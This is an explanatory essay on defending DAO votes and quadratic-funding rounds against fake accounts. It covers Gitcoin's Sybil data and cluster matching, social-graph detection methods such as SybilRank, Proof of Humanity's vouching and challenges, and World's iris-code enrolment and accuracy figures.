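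Gitcoin's *GR15 Fraud Report* gives the number of accounts removed in each of five rounds, and Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* gives the estimates for the first four:

| Round | Donors | Share that Gitcoin squelched | Estimated share that were Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 (September 2021) | 16,597 | 5% | 6% (between 4% and 9%) |
| 12 (December 2021) | 27,260 | 30% | 16% (between 15% and 18%) |
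| 13 (March 2022) | 16,651 | 12% | 14% (between 13% and 15%) |
| 14 (June 2022) | 44,736 | 36% | 22% (between 19% and 25%) |
| 15 (September 2022) | 39,758 | 23% | no estimate |

In rounds 12 and 14, Gitcoin squelched many more accounts than it estimated were fake. If the round 14 estimate is right, at least 6,000 of the 16,073 squelched accounts belonged to real donors. Gitcoin partly blamed its decision to cut human reviews from 12,000 in the previous round to 3,000, which saved between $10,000 and $15,000.

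The estimates also depend on what the analysts counted. For round 12, *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 12* (Bernardineli, 2021) put the share of Sybils at 16.4% excluding squelched accounts and 26.3% including them. The human reviewers had no list of true identities to check their judgments against. The figures are probably good enough to show that fakes were common, but not exactly how fast they grew.

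Many of the operators were "airdrop farming", which means donating small sums from many accounts in the hope that projects would later give free tokens to their early supporters. Gitcoin's *Sybil Analysis*, a manual for people who run rounds, describes them as spraying donations over many projects. They weren't trying to take money from the pool, but their donations still distorted it by earning matches for whichever projects they picked.

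Removing the flagged accounts in round 15 cost 26 projects more than $1,000 each, while 68 gained more than $1,000 and another 168 gained between $100 and $1,000. The flagged accounts had shifted money from many projects to a few. Investigators also found a ring of 33 projects that stood to collect about $250,000 in matching.

### Passport and its stamps

Gitcoin also tried to give more weight to donors who could show they were real. In round 14, a donation from an unverified account counted for half its normal weight in the matching formula. Donors could raise the weight to as much as 150% by linking accounts at services such as GitHub, Google and BrightID, a network in which people vouch for their acquaintances. That summer Gitcoin introduced Passport, which collects such links as "stamps". Each stamp shows that a wallet's owner has another account or has passed some other check, and the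 stamps together make up a score. Passport is now a separate product called Human Passport.

Most stamps show only that someone has set up several accounts, which a patient attacker can also do, so they don't prove personhood. The Circle researchers warn that when millions of dollars are at stake, an attacker can collect or buy credentials for much less than the attack would bring in. With this "stamp farming," the attacker pays for each identity, as with the fees in the voting model, but the number of identities isn't limited.

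The stamps also put off honest donors. In the round 14 brief, the team illustrated this with 100 accounts, 20 of them fake. Strict verification might give 20 accounts full weight and 20 partial weight, and exclude the other 60. If the organizers instead admitted everyone and then removed 15 suspects, two of them by mistake, the round would keep 78 real people and seven fakes. The team argued that the second approach was closer to the aim of giving many people a voice. The numbers are invented, and the team was defending its own method, but real donors did complain that collecting enough stamps was difficult.

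Even with Passport, Gitcoin staff still traced suspected rings by hand in a 2023 round. They also tried two automatic tests, one for wallets first funded by the same source and one for wallets that had recently dealt with other donors. Each test alone flagged a large share of all donors. Gitcoin found that flagging only wallets that failed both reduced this share to between 5% and 10% and caught a much higher proportion of the known rings.

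### Discounts for linked donors

The other approach is to change the formula so that fake accounts earn less, but this can't succeed completely, as Joel_m and umarkhaneth explain in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20*. Suppose a matching formula never let anyone gain by splitting a donation between two wallets. The formula depends only on the donations, so it must treat two real people, Alice and Bob, exactly as it would treat one person, Charlie, who had split the same total between two wallets in the same way. Alice and Bob together therefore can't earn more than Charlie would with one wallet. The same reasoning applies when Charlie is merged with the next donor, and so on until one donor has given everything. One donor earns no match, so the original crowd earns none either, and any formula that fully resists splitting is just a system of plain donations.

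A formula can still make splitting less profitable. A paper by Joel Miller (Joel_m), Weyl and Kanich describes the one that Gitcoin adopted in late 2023 under the name cluster matching. Ordinary quadratic funding rewards every pair of donors, while cluster matching rewards pairs of groups and counts only the donors who belong to one group of the pair and not the other. Gitcoin knew little about its donors, so it treated the donors to each project as a group. Someone who gives to several projects belongs to several groups, with a weight in each equal to the share of their money that went to that project.

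When the 100 accounts each give $1 to one project and nothing to any other, they all belong to one group. There is no second group to pair them with, so their match under the published formula falls from $9,900 to zero. If 50 of the accounts also give $1 to a second project and the other 50 give $1 to a third, the donors form two distinct groups and the match rises to $50. If every account instead gives its extra dollar to a different project, so that no two accounts look alike, the match before scaling is $4,950. The attacker has then given $100 to strangers and recovered half of the original gain. Gitcoin has since revised the formula to account for indirect links between donors, which should make this harder, but the argument about Alice and Bob also applies to the revised version.

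Miller and umarkhaneth tested cluster matching on data from a round with just over 4,000 donors. They simulated the ten largest donors to each project splitting their donations over as many as 100 wallets each. Even with 1,000 fake accounts, no project's share of the pool rose by more than 0.2 percentage points, far less than under ordinary quadratic funding. But the fake accounts were copies of one another, which are the easiest kind for such a formula to discount. Miller and umarkhaneth said they had tried many other strategies and that a more skilled attacker might find a better one.

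They also calculated how much money each defense would have moved between projects in Gitcoin's nineteenth round, held in late 2023. Passport's stamps alone would have moved 9,643 DAI (a digital currency worth about a dollar), and cluster matching would have moved 180,234 DAI. A new Passport model, which scores a wallet by comparing its transaction history with those of known humans and known Sybils, would have moved 82,356 DAI alone and 227,453 DAI with cluster matching. They warned that the model might look good because nobody had yet had a chance to game it, whereas people had had many rounds to learn to game stamps.

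The amount of money moved doesn't show whether it went to the right projects, so a member of the team rated each project's legitimacy from 1 to 5, a method the authors call "hand-wavey". By these ratings, the model moved money from doubtful projects to sound ones. This evidence would be more convincing if someone outside Gitcoin had done the rating without knowing the results.

Between late 2023 and 2025, organizers used cluster matching, or a blend of it with the ordinary formula, in 32 of 38 rounds. Those 32 rounds distributed about $4 million of the $4.5 million total. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. All of them thought cluster matching divided money better than the ordinary formula, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. One manager pointed out that if several donors independently conclude that the same projects deserve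 support, cluster matching treats their agreement as a sign that they are linked.

### Who loses the match

Gitcoin used both the model and cluster matching in its twentieth round, in spring 2024. Its staff had stopped squelching accounts themselves one round earlier. According to Gitcoin's *GG20 Program Round Matching Results*, the model classified 42% of the wallets as very likely to be Sybils, and those wallets had given 23% of the money. Gitcoin admitted that the model sometimes misclassifies newcomers as Sybils because they have little transaction history, which makes it difficult to compare the 42% with the earlier estimates.

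Project owners found the results hard to understand. One team in that round, WalletX, had the most donors and the most money in its category after a last-day publicity drive, but came second in matching. In the spring 2025 round, a participant noticed that a project with 79 donors and $250 in donations had received $356 in matching, while one with 41 donors and $80 had received $5,298. The first project's donors might have been fake accounts, newcomers, or real supporters who gave to nothing else. It is impossible to tell which from the totals, and the defenses penalize all three groups.

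Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) also reports that Gitcoin removed two projects for rewarding their donors, which it forbids. A commenter below the results alleged a more elaborate scheme, in which projects sent money through intermediate steps to addresses that had passed Passport's checks, and these addresses donated almost all of it back. Gitcoin said it was investigating. If the allegation is correct, the checks and the discount both missed accounts that one party was funding.

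In the quadratic funding rounds of October 2025, donors needed a score above 50 from the model or above 15 from stamps, and only donations of more than $1 qualified for matching. Gitcoin's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) reports that organizers searched by hand for fake donors who had passed these checks, and that removing them made no practical difference after cluster matching. Either the defenses had worked, or the remaining fakes looked enough like ordinary donors to escape the search too. One project, Recon, ranked fifth by money raised but 28th by match. Only nine of its donations, worth about $150, qualified, and four of those came from people who gave to no other project.

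Human Passport decided whose donations counted in these rounds while raising money in one of them, as it told newsletter readers in *Last call*. It received $10,000, the most that any project in its round could get. Nobody has shown that it favored itself, but it had an obvious conflict of interest.

By then Gitcoin was using quadratic funding as only one of several methods to distribute about $1.8 million. Another of the October rounds, for privacy software, combined quadratic funding with secret ballots and required every voter to hold a Human Passport. The Gitcoin organizers were confident that this had kept out bots, but they thought large, coordinated communities could still have swung the result and did not know whether any had.

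## Can a network of acquaintances tell real people from duplicates?

An attacker can open a thousand accounts in an afternoon and link them all to one another. Getting real people to vouch for them is much slower, because the attacker has to win over each person separately. The attacker's accounts will therefore probably have many links among themselves and few to anybody else. Since 2006, computer scientists have tried to find duplicates by looking for groups of accounts with few links to the rest of the network.

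Douceur showed that counting how many others vouch for an identity isn't enough. Newer methods examine the whole network, so fakes gain little by vouching for one another.

### Walks that should meet

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2006) treats the network as a graph. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts whose owners trust each other, as colleagues or relatives might. A line between a fake account and an honest one is an "attack edge". The attacker can create one only by deceiving somebody, and each deceived person links to just one of the attacker's accounts. The number of attack edges therefore depends on how many people the attacker fools, not on how many accounts the attacker opens.

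Every account starts a walk through the graph that passes from friend to friend for a fixed number of steps, about 2,000 in a network of a million people. A member accepts a stranger if their walks cross. Two walks that stay among honest accounts will very probably cross, but a walk that starts among the fakes has to go through an attack edge to reach them.

SybilGuard also limits how many fakes can use the same attack edge. Each account decides in advance where to send walks that arrive from each friend, so all the walks that come through one attack edge follow a single path on the honest side and differ only in how many steps they have left. A walk of 2,000 steps has at most about 2,000 possible values for the number of steps left, and the member accepts only one account for each value.

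In a network of a million honest members, SybilGuard could still accept a million fake accounts from an attacker who fooled 500 people. Above about 15,000 attack edges, it no longer guarantees any limit on the number of fakes.

*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues) replaced the long walk with many short ones and compared only the last link of each. If the network has *m* links, and the member and the stranger each end up with √*m* of them at random, the chance that they share at least one is 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%. If both take twice as many walks, it rises to about 98%. Short walks rarely cross an attack edge, and in simulations SybilLimit accepted only about ten fakes for each attack edge. At that rate, an attacker would have to fool nearly 100,000 people before the fakes outnumbered a million honest members.

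Yu and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind can reduce the number of fakes per attack edge to zero. At ten fakes per edge, an attacker who wanted 60 extra votes would need to deceive about six people. That is much harder than opening 60 wallets, but it may be worth the effort when a vote controls a large treasury.

Both methods assume that the honest part of the network is "fast mixing", which means that a short random walk from any account could end almost anywhere. Yu and colleagues found that 10 to 20 steps were enough in tests on the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and on DBLP, a network of research co-authors.

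### Spreading trust through a small graph

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, presents SybilRank, a method for companies that can see their whole network. The company gives "trust" points to a few accounts that it has checked by hand. In each round, every account divides its points equally among its friends. After a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, the company divides each account's points by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result. Those at the bottom are the most likely to be fake.

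Suppose Ana, Ben, Caro and Dev all know one another. An attacker has four accounts, all linked to one another, and has persuaded Dev to link to the first. The company has checked that Ana is a real person and gives her 432 points.

| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 points per friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 432 | 0 | 132 | 80 | 26.7 |
| Ben | 3 | 0 | 144 | 84 | 96 | 32.0 |
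| Caro | 3 | 0 | 144 | 84 | 96 | 32.0 |
| Dev | 4 | 0 | 144 | 96 | 109 | 27.3 |
| Fake 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 24 | 6.0 |
| Fakes 2, 3 and 4 (each) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 3.0 |

After three rounds, every real person has more than four times as many points per friend as any fake. Opening more accounts wouldn't help the attacker, because only 60 of the 432 points can cross Dev's link in three rounds, however many fakes are behind it. But the company has to stop early, because if the rounds went on indefinitely, all eight accounts would approach 16.6 points per friend.

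Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank on a 2011 copy of Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with about 11 million accounts. Tuenti employed 14 people to check accounts that users had reported, and only about 5% of those accounts were fake. The researchers inspected the 2,000 accounts that SybilRank ranked lowest and found that all were fake. Samples suggested that about 90% of the lowest 200,000 were also fake.

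Above that point, the share of fakes fell to about 50% and then to about 10%, because some fakes had befriended many real users. The researchers could not publish how many fakes SybilRank had missed because of Tuenti's confidentiality rules. Tuenti was invitation-only, so nearly every fake was linked to the user who had invited it, which made isolated fakes rarer than on an open network.

Boshmaf (2016) reports that Íntegro, a rival system, was up to ten times as precise as SybilRank at Tuenti. *Friend or Faux* (2020) describes SybilEdge, which detected new fake accounts on Facebook after they had sent only a few friend requests. SybilEdge uses differences in how people respond to requests from fake and real users.

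### Real strangers look like fakes

Suppose the last four accounts in the table belong to real people in another town, and Dev is the only member who knows any of them. The graph is the same, so the scores are the same, and four real people end up at the bottom of the list.

*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) showed that this problem is general. It compared four methods, including SybilGuard and SybilLimit, on an artificial network with two communities of 256 people. All four ranked the trusted account's own community first, though they ordered people differently within each community. An ordinary algorithm for finding communities detected fakes about as well as the specialized methods.

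The researchers then attached 256 fake accounts to a network of 512 honest ones through 40 links. They gradually rearranged the honest accounts into two communities, without changing how many links each account had. As the communities grew more separate, the methods became little better than guessing. Eight real networks showed the same pattern, with a correlation of −0.81 between how strongly a network was divided and how well the methods worked.

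An attacker who knows the network can do even better by placing the fakes' links close to the trusted account. When the researchers tested this on a Facebook network of 514 graduate students at Rice University, the methods ranked the fakes above the real students.

Alvisi, Clement and colleagues (2013) reviewed the evidence in *The Evolution of Sybil Defense via Social Networks* and doubted both main assumptions. Real people accepted friend requests from fakes much more often than the methods allowed for, and social networks seemed to mix more slowly than Yu and colleagues had found. Part of the disagreement about mixing arises because SybilLimit is meant to run only after repeatedly removing every account with fewer than five links, which makes a network mix faster.

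This step removed 86% of the accounts in a network of Wikipedia editors, 36% in one of Facebook users in New Orleans, and 73% in DBLP, where SybilLimit still performed poorly. SybilLimit in effect treats the removed people as fakes. They can sometimes vote through a better-connected friend's account, but then they don't really have a vote of their own.

Real attackers also behaved differently from those in the models. On the Chinese network RenRen, most of the fake accounts that researchers found had no links to one another, and each had befriended many real users. Alvisi and colleagues tested five detection methods against a simulation of this attack on Facebook data. The probability that a method ranked a random honest account above a random fake was between 0.34 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from chance.

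Simpler checks worked well on RenRen. Researchers there flagged accounts if people rejected more than half of their friend requests and their friends rarely knew one another. This caught more than 98% of the fakes and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of real users. A fake can avoid both checks by befriending other fakes, but then it becomes part of the kind of cluster that SybilRank is good at finding. Alvisi and colleagues therefore recommend combining several kinds of check.

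### Who gets left out

The people most likely to be mistaken for duplicates are those with few acquaintances in the network and those whose community has little contact with the majority. This could affect immigrants, speakers of a minority language and people in remote places. Newcomers are also at risk because they have few links, so Cao and colleagues left very recent users out of their ranking.

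Cao and colleagues handle separate communities by putting a trusted account in each. At Tuenti they used an algorithm to find the communities and then inspected about 100 accounts spread across them. Placing trusted accounts this way improved the accuracy of every method they simulated, but it requires an operator who can see the whole network and decide whom to trust first, and many DAOs have no such operator. It also can't help a community that the algorithm overlooks. *SybilShield* (2013) presents another method for divided networks that wrongly flags fewer honest people than earlier methods.

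Mistakes are also more serious in an election, because a DAO that wrongly removes somebody from its list of voters takes away their vote. A social network can ask a suspicious user to solve a puzzle or have an employee look at the account, and Cao and colleagues intended SybilRank to guide such checks.

SumUp, one of the methods that Viswanath and colleagues tested, collects votes through the network without trying to identify fakes. Outside a central zone around the vote collector, it lets only one vote through each link. A thousand fakes behind one such link would therefore get only one vote counted, but a real community of 256 people with five links to the central zone would get only about five.

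Defenders of these methods can fairly object that critics tested them on networks like Facebook, where people accept requests from near-strangers, while Yu and colleagues had in mind relationships of strong trust. But networks with more demanding links don't seem to be better connected. Viswanath and colleagues measured how divided networks are on a scale where zero means no more divided than a random network. Three networks of scientific co-authors scored between 0.62 and 0.79, while Wikipedia's network of votes on administrators scored 0.35.

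According to Alvisi and colleagues, Yu later suggested either protecting only the well-connected core of a network or giving up the strict guarantees. Alvisi and colleagues preferred to let each user rank the accounts in their own community by how far they can trust them. This ranking is useful for choosing whose computer should store a file, but an election needs one list of voters that everybody accepts.

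### Webs of trust in use

Some projects have asked people to build a network of acquaintances to prove that they are real. Siddarth and colleagues reviewed seven identity projects in 2020, and all those with members were small.

BrightID, the network of acquaintances that Gitcoin's donors could link to, holds weekly online meetings where newcomers can make their first connections. It then runs GroupSybilRank, a version of SybilRank that uses links between groups as well as individuals. Each application that uses BrightID can choose its own trusted accounts and rules, so a person might count as real in one vote but not in another.

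In September 2020, 556 people had a positive BrightID score. A group with no connection to existing members had no established way to join, like the four real people in the other town. Siddarth and colleagues thought that adding trusted accounts might solve this, but would be difficult to do for many groups. They noted that nobody had yet shown how well GroupSybilRank resisted attack. A charity planned to pay each user a dollar a month, partly to tempt attackers into revealing the system's weaknesses.

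Duniter, which issues a currency to its members, requires five vouches for each newcomer. Members promise to vouch only for people they have met or can reach in several ways, and newcomers must be within five connections of certain well-connected members. These rules slow an attacker and give members time to notice the attack, but they also slow honest people. After seven years of development, about 2,800 people held the currency, and the network was growing slowly in France and nearby countries.

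Members of Humanity DAO voted on applicants after looking at their social media profiles, and rejected applicants lost a fee. The DAO opened in May 2019 and admitted about 640 people. Its founder told Siddarth and colleagues that attackers had changed its contract so that joining became prohibitively expensive, and the DAO closed in January 2020. Its security depended on who controlled the rules as well as who was on the list.

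### Proof of Humanity

Proof of Humanity, which opened in 2021, uses vouching and paid challenges instead of graph analysis. Its founders were Kleros, a service in which paid jurors settle disputes online, and the Democracy Earth Foundation. Cossar, Merk and colleagues (2024), in *Proof of humanity*, call it the first Sybil-resistant list of "unique and singular" humans on Ethereum. Siddarth and colleagues had described the plan as promising, but two of the four, Santiago Siri and Paula Berman, worked for Democracy Earth.

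To join the Proof of Humanity list, an applicant submits a photo, a short description and a video of themselves, and pays a deposit. Someone already on the list has to vouch for them. According to Kleros' *Proof of Humanity FAQ*, anyone then has three and a half days to challenge the application, and jurors decide disputed cases. A successful applicant stays on the list for a year and then has to renew. If jurors find that an applicant is a duplicate, the person who vouched loses their deposit and their own place on the list, and the deposit goes to whoever exposed the duplicate.

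This gives strangers a reason to look for duplicates, so Proof of Humanity doesn't need staff to inspect every account. But a challenger has to notice that the same face appears in two videos, which gets harder as the list grows. MEDLab's *Proof of Humanity DAO* (2026), a case study from a research group at the University of Colorado Boulder, describes rapid growth but gives no figures for enrolment, duplicates or wrongful rejections, so it doesn't show how well the challenges worked.

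Honest people can lose out under Proof of Humanity's rules. Kleros' *Proof of Humanity Registry Policy* allows a challenge when an application breaks the submission rules, even if nobody suspects fraud. agoracitizen.network's *What we think about Proof of Humanity* notes that applicants get their deposit back if they succeed, so a badly made video can cost an honest person money. Anyone can also request a member's removal. A member reported as dead can respond with a video of themselves reading out a code from a recent blockchain block, which proves that the recording is new. If they can't, the policy treats them as dead.

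In *[Phase 1] HIP-55*, a discussion of rule changes, one member agreed that missed notifications were already a problem. Members who missed one had to pay to apply again, though the same member expected a planned move to a cheaper blockchain to reduce the cost. People who can't afford the deposit, or who don't want a video of their face on a public list beside their wallet address, may not apply at all.

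Proof of Humanity's *Unlocking New Possibilities* calls the system "AI-resistant" and describes social graph analysis as complex and vulnerable to advances in AI. This comparison seems too generous to Proof of Humanity. Siddarth and colleagues warned in 2020 that online meetings could prove personhood only for as long as people could recognise faked video, and a recorded clip like Proof of Humanity's is easier to fake than a live conversation. Much of the system's security therefore comes from vouchers, who are supposed to know the applicants. The vouchers also form a web of trust, though one in which a false vouch costs money.

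### A DAO of verified people splits

Soon after the registry opened, its founders handed control to a DAO in which every registered person had one vote. The DAO controlled the registry's contracts, a digital currency called UBI that the project gave to each registered person as a basic income, and a treasury of 4 million UBI. Its members also had to decide what the registry was for.

MEDLab attributes the DAO's failure to disagreement and poor organization. Members argued about who should run their discussion groups on the messaging service Telegram. Anyone unhappy with a group could easily start another, so rival groups multiplied and compromise became harder. The DAO set up a Mission Board to carry out decisions that its contracts couldn't enforce, but Kleros and Democracy Earth fought there over the project's direction. UBI also lost most of its value within a few months, which added to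 the tension.

Duplicate voters play no part in MEDLab's account. The identity checks don't seem to have caused the dispute, and more accurate checks wouldn't have settled it, because the registry had already accepted the people on both sides as real. The one-person-one-vote rule kept a rich member from simply buying the result, but it didn't give the members a common purpose or a good place to argue about one.

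In November 2022 the members agreed to a "Peaceful Fork". Each side wrote a constitution, and people voted for the one they wanted to continue under. By April 2026 only the version Kleros supported still seemed to be active.

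## Can scanning bodies give each person exactly one vote?

Members of Proof of Humanity had to notice when the same face appeared in two videos. A biometric system automates this check by measuring part of each applicant's body and comparing the result with those of everyone already enrolled. Faces are too alike for this to work reliably, since even a good face-recognition program wrongly matches about one pair of strangers in 1,000. Daugman, in *Understanding Biometric Entropy and Iris Capacity*, points out that a group of only 38 people contains 703 pairs, so it probably contains a false match.

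The iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, varies far more, even between identical twins or one person's two eyes. John Daugman, a Cambridge computer scientist, introduced the standard way of comparing irises in 1993. World, formerly Worldcoin, uses it to give each person one digital identity, a World ID. The project, co-founded by Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, opened to the public in July 2023. It scans irises with the Orb, a metal ball about the size of a football.

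### From an eye to a World ID

The applicant first installs an app, which creates a private and a public key, as wallet software does. The applicant then goes to an Orb, shows it the public key as a QR code, and looks into its camera (Buterin 2023, *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*). The Orb checks that the applicant is a living person and takes infrared pictures of both eyes.

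WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter from Worldcoin's 2023 white paper, describes how software turns a picture of an eye into an iris code of more than 10,000 bits. The software finds the iris, marks any part that an eyelid or eyelash covers, and unrolls the ring into a rectangle, which cancels out differences in pupil size and head tilt. It then passes small wave patterns over the rectangle and records two bits at each point, depending on how the texture there responds to the waves.

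To compare two codes, the software calculates the share of visible bits that differ. Codes from different eyes agree about as often as two series of coin tosses, so the share is close to 0.5, but the average falls to 0.45 because the software tries several rotations and keeps the best match. Codes from two pictures of the same eye, taken weeks apart, typically differ in about 0.2 of their bits and rarely in more than 0.3. The share falls below 0.38 for different eyes only about once in six million comparisons. A threshold between 0.3 and 0.38 therefore distinguishes the same eye from different eyes well.

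If the newcomer's codes match nobody's, the Orb signs a message that puts the newcomer's public key on World's list.

### One ballot per secret

A voter who signed ballots with a listed key would leave a public record of every vote. World avoids this with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Buterin's *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025) gives a simplified version. The voter's phone holds a secret number *s*, and the public list holds H(*s*), where H is a scrambling function that nobody can reverse. To vote on proposal 12, the phone computes H(*s*, proposal 12) and proves that this value and some entry on the list were computed from the same *s*, without showing which entry. If the voter tries again from another wallet, the phone produces the same value, and the contract rejects the ballot. Proposal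 13 produces an unrelated value, so nobody can link the two votes. The proof can also include the voter's choice, as WorldDAO's *Worldcoin Protocol* notes.

The proposer with 61 wallets would get one vote under this scheme. However, the mathematics guarantees only one ballot per secret, so enrolment alone must ensure that each person has only one secret.

Someone who loses a phone, or whose key a thief has copied, needs a way to enrol again and cancel the old ID. But a member could vote, return to an Orb, and get a new secret that gives a new value for proposal 12, so the contract would accept a second ballot. Taking a snapshot of the list before voting starts, as in token voting, would prevent this, though anyone whose phone is stolen during the vote would lose their say in it.

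### Who keeps the codes

World has to keep every iris code in some form because it must compare each newcomer with everyone before them. In 2023 Tools for Humanity, the company that makes the Orb, did this on its own server, according to WorldDAO's *Biometric Uniqueness Service*. In May 2024 the project moved to a system that splits the codes among several computers, and it deleted the old codes, according to ID Tech's *Worldcoin Upgrades Biometric Processing System, Deletes Old Iris Codes* (2024).

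Suppose, in a simplified version of splitting, that one bit of a code is 1. The Orb sends the random numbers 47 and 83 to two computers and 73 to a third. The three numbers add up to 203, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 101. Any two of them are equally consistent with a 0 or a 1, so two operators who combine their numbers learn nothing about the bit. By exchanging messages, the three computers can add and multiply the split numbers to check whether two codes match without reassembling either. World's real method is more elaborate, and how many operators would have to collude to rebuild a code depends on the method.

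Since May 2025 World has used a faster version. Its partners include Nethermind, a blockchain company, and universities in Erlangen, South Korea and Berkeley. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that neither Tools for Humanity nor the World Foundation runs any of the computers. Crowdfund Insider's *World ID Privacy and Performance Now Enhanced with AMPC* (2025) reports that the system makes up to 50 million comparisons a second. At that speed, checking one newcomer against 18 million people takes less than half a second. Enrolling a billion people would require about 500 million billion comparisons, which would take more than 300 years, so World would need much more hardware.

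Splitting the codes protects people from a curious operator or a thief who breaks into one computer. This protection matters more for iris codes than for passwords, because a person can't get new irises. *The Orb's Eye*, from INSS, an institute at the US National Defense University, warns that for this reason the theft of even derived codes would raise the risk of identity theft.

### What a voter has to trust

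WorldDAO's protocol chapter understates the risk by calling the Orb the only component that people have to trust, since the phone and the computers that compare codes can fail too. But the Orb is certainly the most dangerous point of failure. In a web of trust, each deceived person admits a limited number of fakes, whereas one corrupted Orb or corrupt manufacturer could sign credentials for any number of imaginary people. Buterin noted in 2023 that outsiders could not verify that an Orb had no back door, and that Tools for Humanity was the only manufacturer.

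Tiago Sada, chief product officer of Tools for Humanity, says that "Everything is open source and auditable" (Nusca, 2026, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*), but the company itself describes only "much of" the Orb as open source. Even if all the code were published, inspectors would have to open a particular Orb to confirm that it runs that code.

Buterin suggests limiting the damage by making each World ID able to prove which Orb or manufacturer issued it. A community could then reject every ID from a bad Orb. Honest people who enrolled there would also lose their votes until they could enrol elsewhere.

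An issuer can also do harm by refusing people or shutting down, even if it never issues a fake credential. In IPTF's *Resilient plural identity*, a team describes two private payment systems it built, both of which admitted only people with a credential from one checking service. If that service shut down, new users could not join, and people it had already approved could no longer prove their approval, even though the rest of the software still worked.

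The phone that holds the user's key is the most ordinary weakness. Anyone who copies the key can vote as its owner, and the iris scan doesn't prevent this because it happened months earlier. World's designers proposed comparing the user's face with an encrypted picture from the Orb stored on the phone, or sending the user back to an Orb. A DAO could ask for such a check before an important vote, though this would be somewhat inconvenient for voters.

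### Room for a billion people

An iris check can mistake a newcomer for someone already enrolled (a false match), which denies an honest person their vote. It can also fail to recognise someone who has enrolled before (a false non-match), which gives a cheat a second vote.

False matches become more common as the list grows. If the chance of a false match in one comparison is *p*, and *N* people have enrolled, the chance that a newcomer matches at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* equal to one in a billion:

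| People enrolled | Chance that a newcomer is wrongly rejected |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 1% |
| 100 million | 10% |
| 1 billion | 63% |

About 50,000 of the first 10 million applicants would be wrongly turned away, and roughly a third of the first billion. The first false match would probably come much sooner. Daugman's formula, √(1.386/*p*), gives the number of people at which at least one false match becomes more likely than not, which is about 37,000 here.

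The operator can lower *p* by demanding a closer match. Daugman calculates that lowering the share of bits allowed to differ by one percentage point makes false matches nearly ten times rarer. The US standards agency NIST tested his predictions with 1.2 trillion comparisons between two populations that could not have had members in common. At a threshold of 0.33, Daugman predicted one false match in 3.1 million comparisons, and NIST measured one in 3.4 million. At 0.28, he predicted one in 92 billion, and NIST measured one in 40 billion. These results strongly support his predictions for ordinary irises and cameras, but the test did not cover people who try to fool the system.

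A stricter threshold misses more repeat visitors. Using both eyes involves a similar choice. The system can treat a newcomer as already enrolled if either eye matches, or only if both do. WorldDAO's chapter gives error rates for three systems, one based on Daugman's results, one on a leading commercial product from NEC, and one on Worldcoin's cautious early guess. With 10 million people enrolled, and treating the two eyes as independent, they work out as follows:

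| System | Errors per eye (false match; false non-match) | Honest newcomers rejected if either eye counts | Honest newcomers rejected if both must match | Repeat visitors accepted if either eye counts | Repeat visitors accepted if both must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daugman | 1 in 9 million; 0.014% | 89% | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 51 million | 1 in 3,600 |
| NEC | 1 in 100 million; 4.5% | 18% | 1 in a billion | 1 in 500 | 1 in 11 |
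| Early guess | 1 in a million; 0.5% | nearly all | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 100 |

The either-eye rule is very good at catching duplicates but stops working after a few million people, so WorldDAO's chapter concludes that a system for billions must require both eyes to match. That makes cheating easier, because a cheat needs only one eye to go unrecognised. Unlike the risk of a false match, the chance of missing a cheat doesn't rise as the list grows, because the cheat has only one earlier entry to avoid matching. If that chance is one in 100, as an early guess put it, getting a second ID would take about 100 visits to an Orb on average. That is a respectable barrier, provided that somebody notices a person who keeps coming back.

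False matches with strangers are nearly independent between a person's two eyes, but failures to recognize a repeat visitor are less so, because a blink spoils both pictures at once. The last column may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic.

Errors are also more common for some groups than for others. Irises of people of sub-Saharan African descent tend to have a coarser texture, which carries less information. Daugman estimates that the information in an iris ranges from about 225 to 265 bits across ethnic groups. With one eye and a threshold of 0.28, a false match would become likely once the list held 134,000 people at the bottom of that range, or just over a million at the top. By Daugman's formula, false matches are about 58 times as common at the bottom of the range as at the top. Using both eyes makes false matches very rare, but if a system does start turning honest people away,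 it will probably start with those whose irises carry the least information.

### How accurate is World's check?

Worldcoin's white paper claimed a false match rate of one in 40 trillion. If this is right, only about 12,500 of the first billion applicants would be wrongly rejected, and with a billion people enrolled, a newcomer would have a one in 40,000 chance of being wrongly rejected.

The published test can't establish such a small number. It used 2.5 million pairs of iris pictures from 303 people, and the software classified all of them correctly. When *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, or about one in 830,000 here. But the same people appeared in many of the pairs, so the trials weren't independent and this bound is too low. The small number seems to have been calculated instead. The chapter gives a theoretical probability of 1.6 in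 10 million that the distance between codes from different eyes falls below 0.38, and squaring that for two eyes gives one in 39 trillion.

The check could work at scale even if false matches were as common as the test allows. A false match rate of one in 830,000 for each eye becomes one in about 690 billion for both, so with a billion people enrolled, roughly one newcomer in 700 would be wrongly rejected. That would be unpleasant but manageable for a state if rejected people could appeal.

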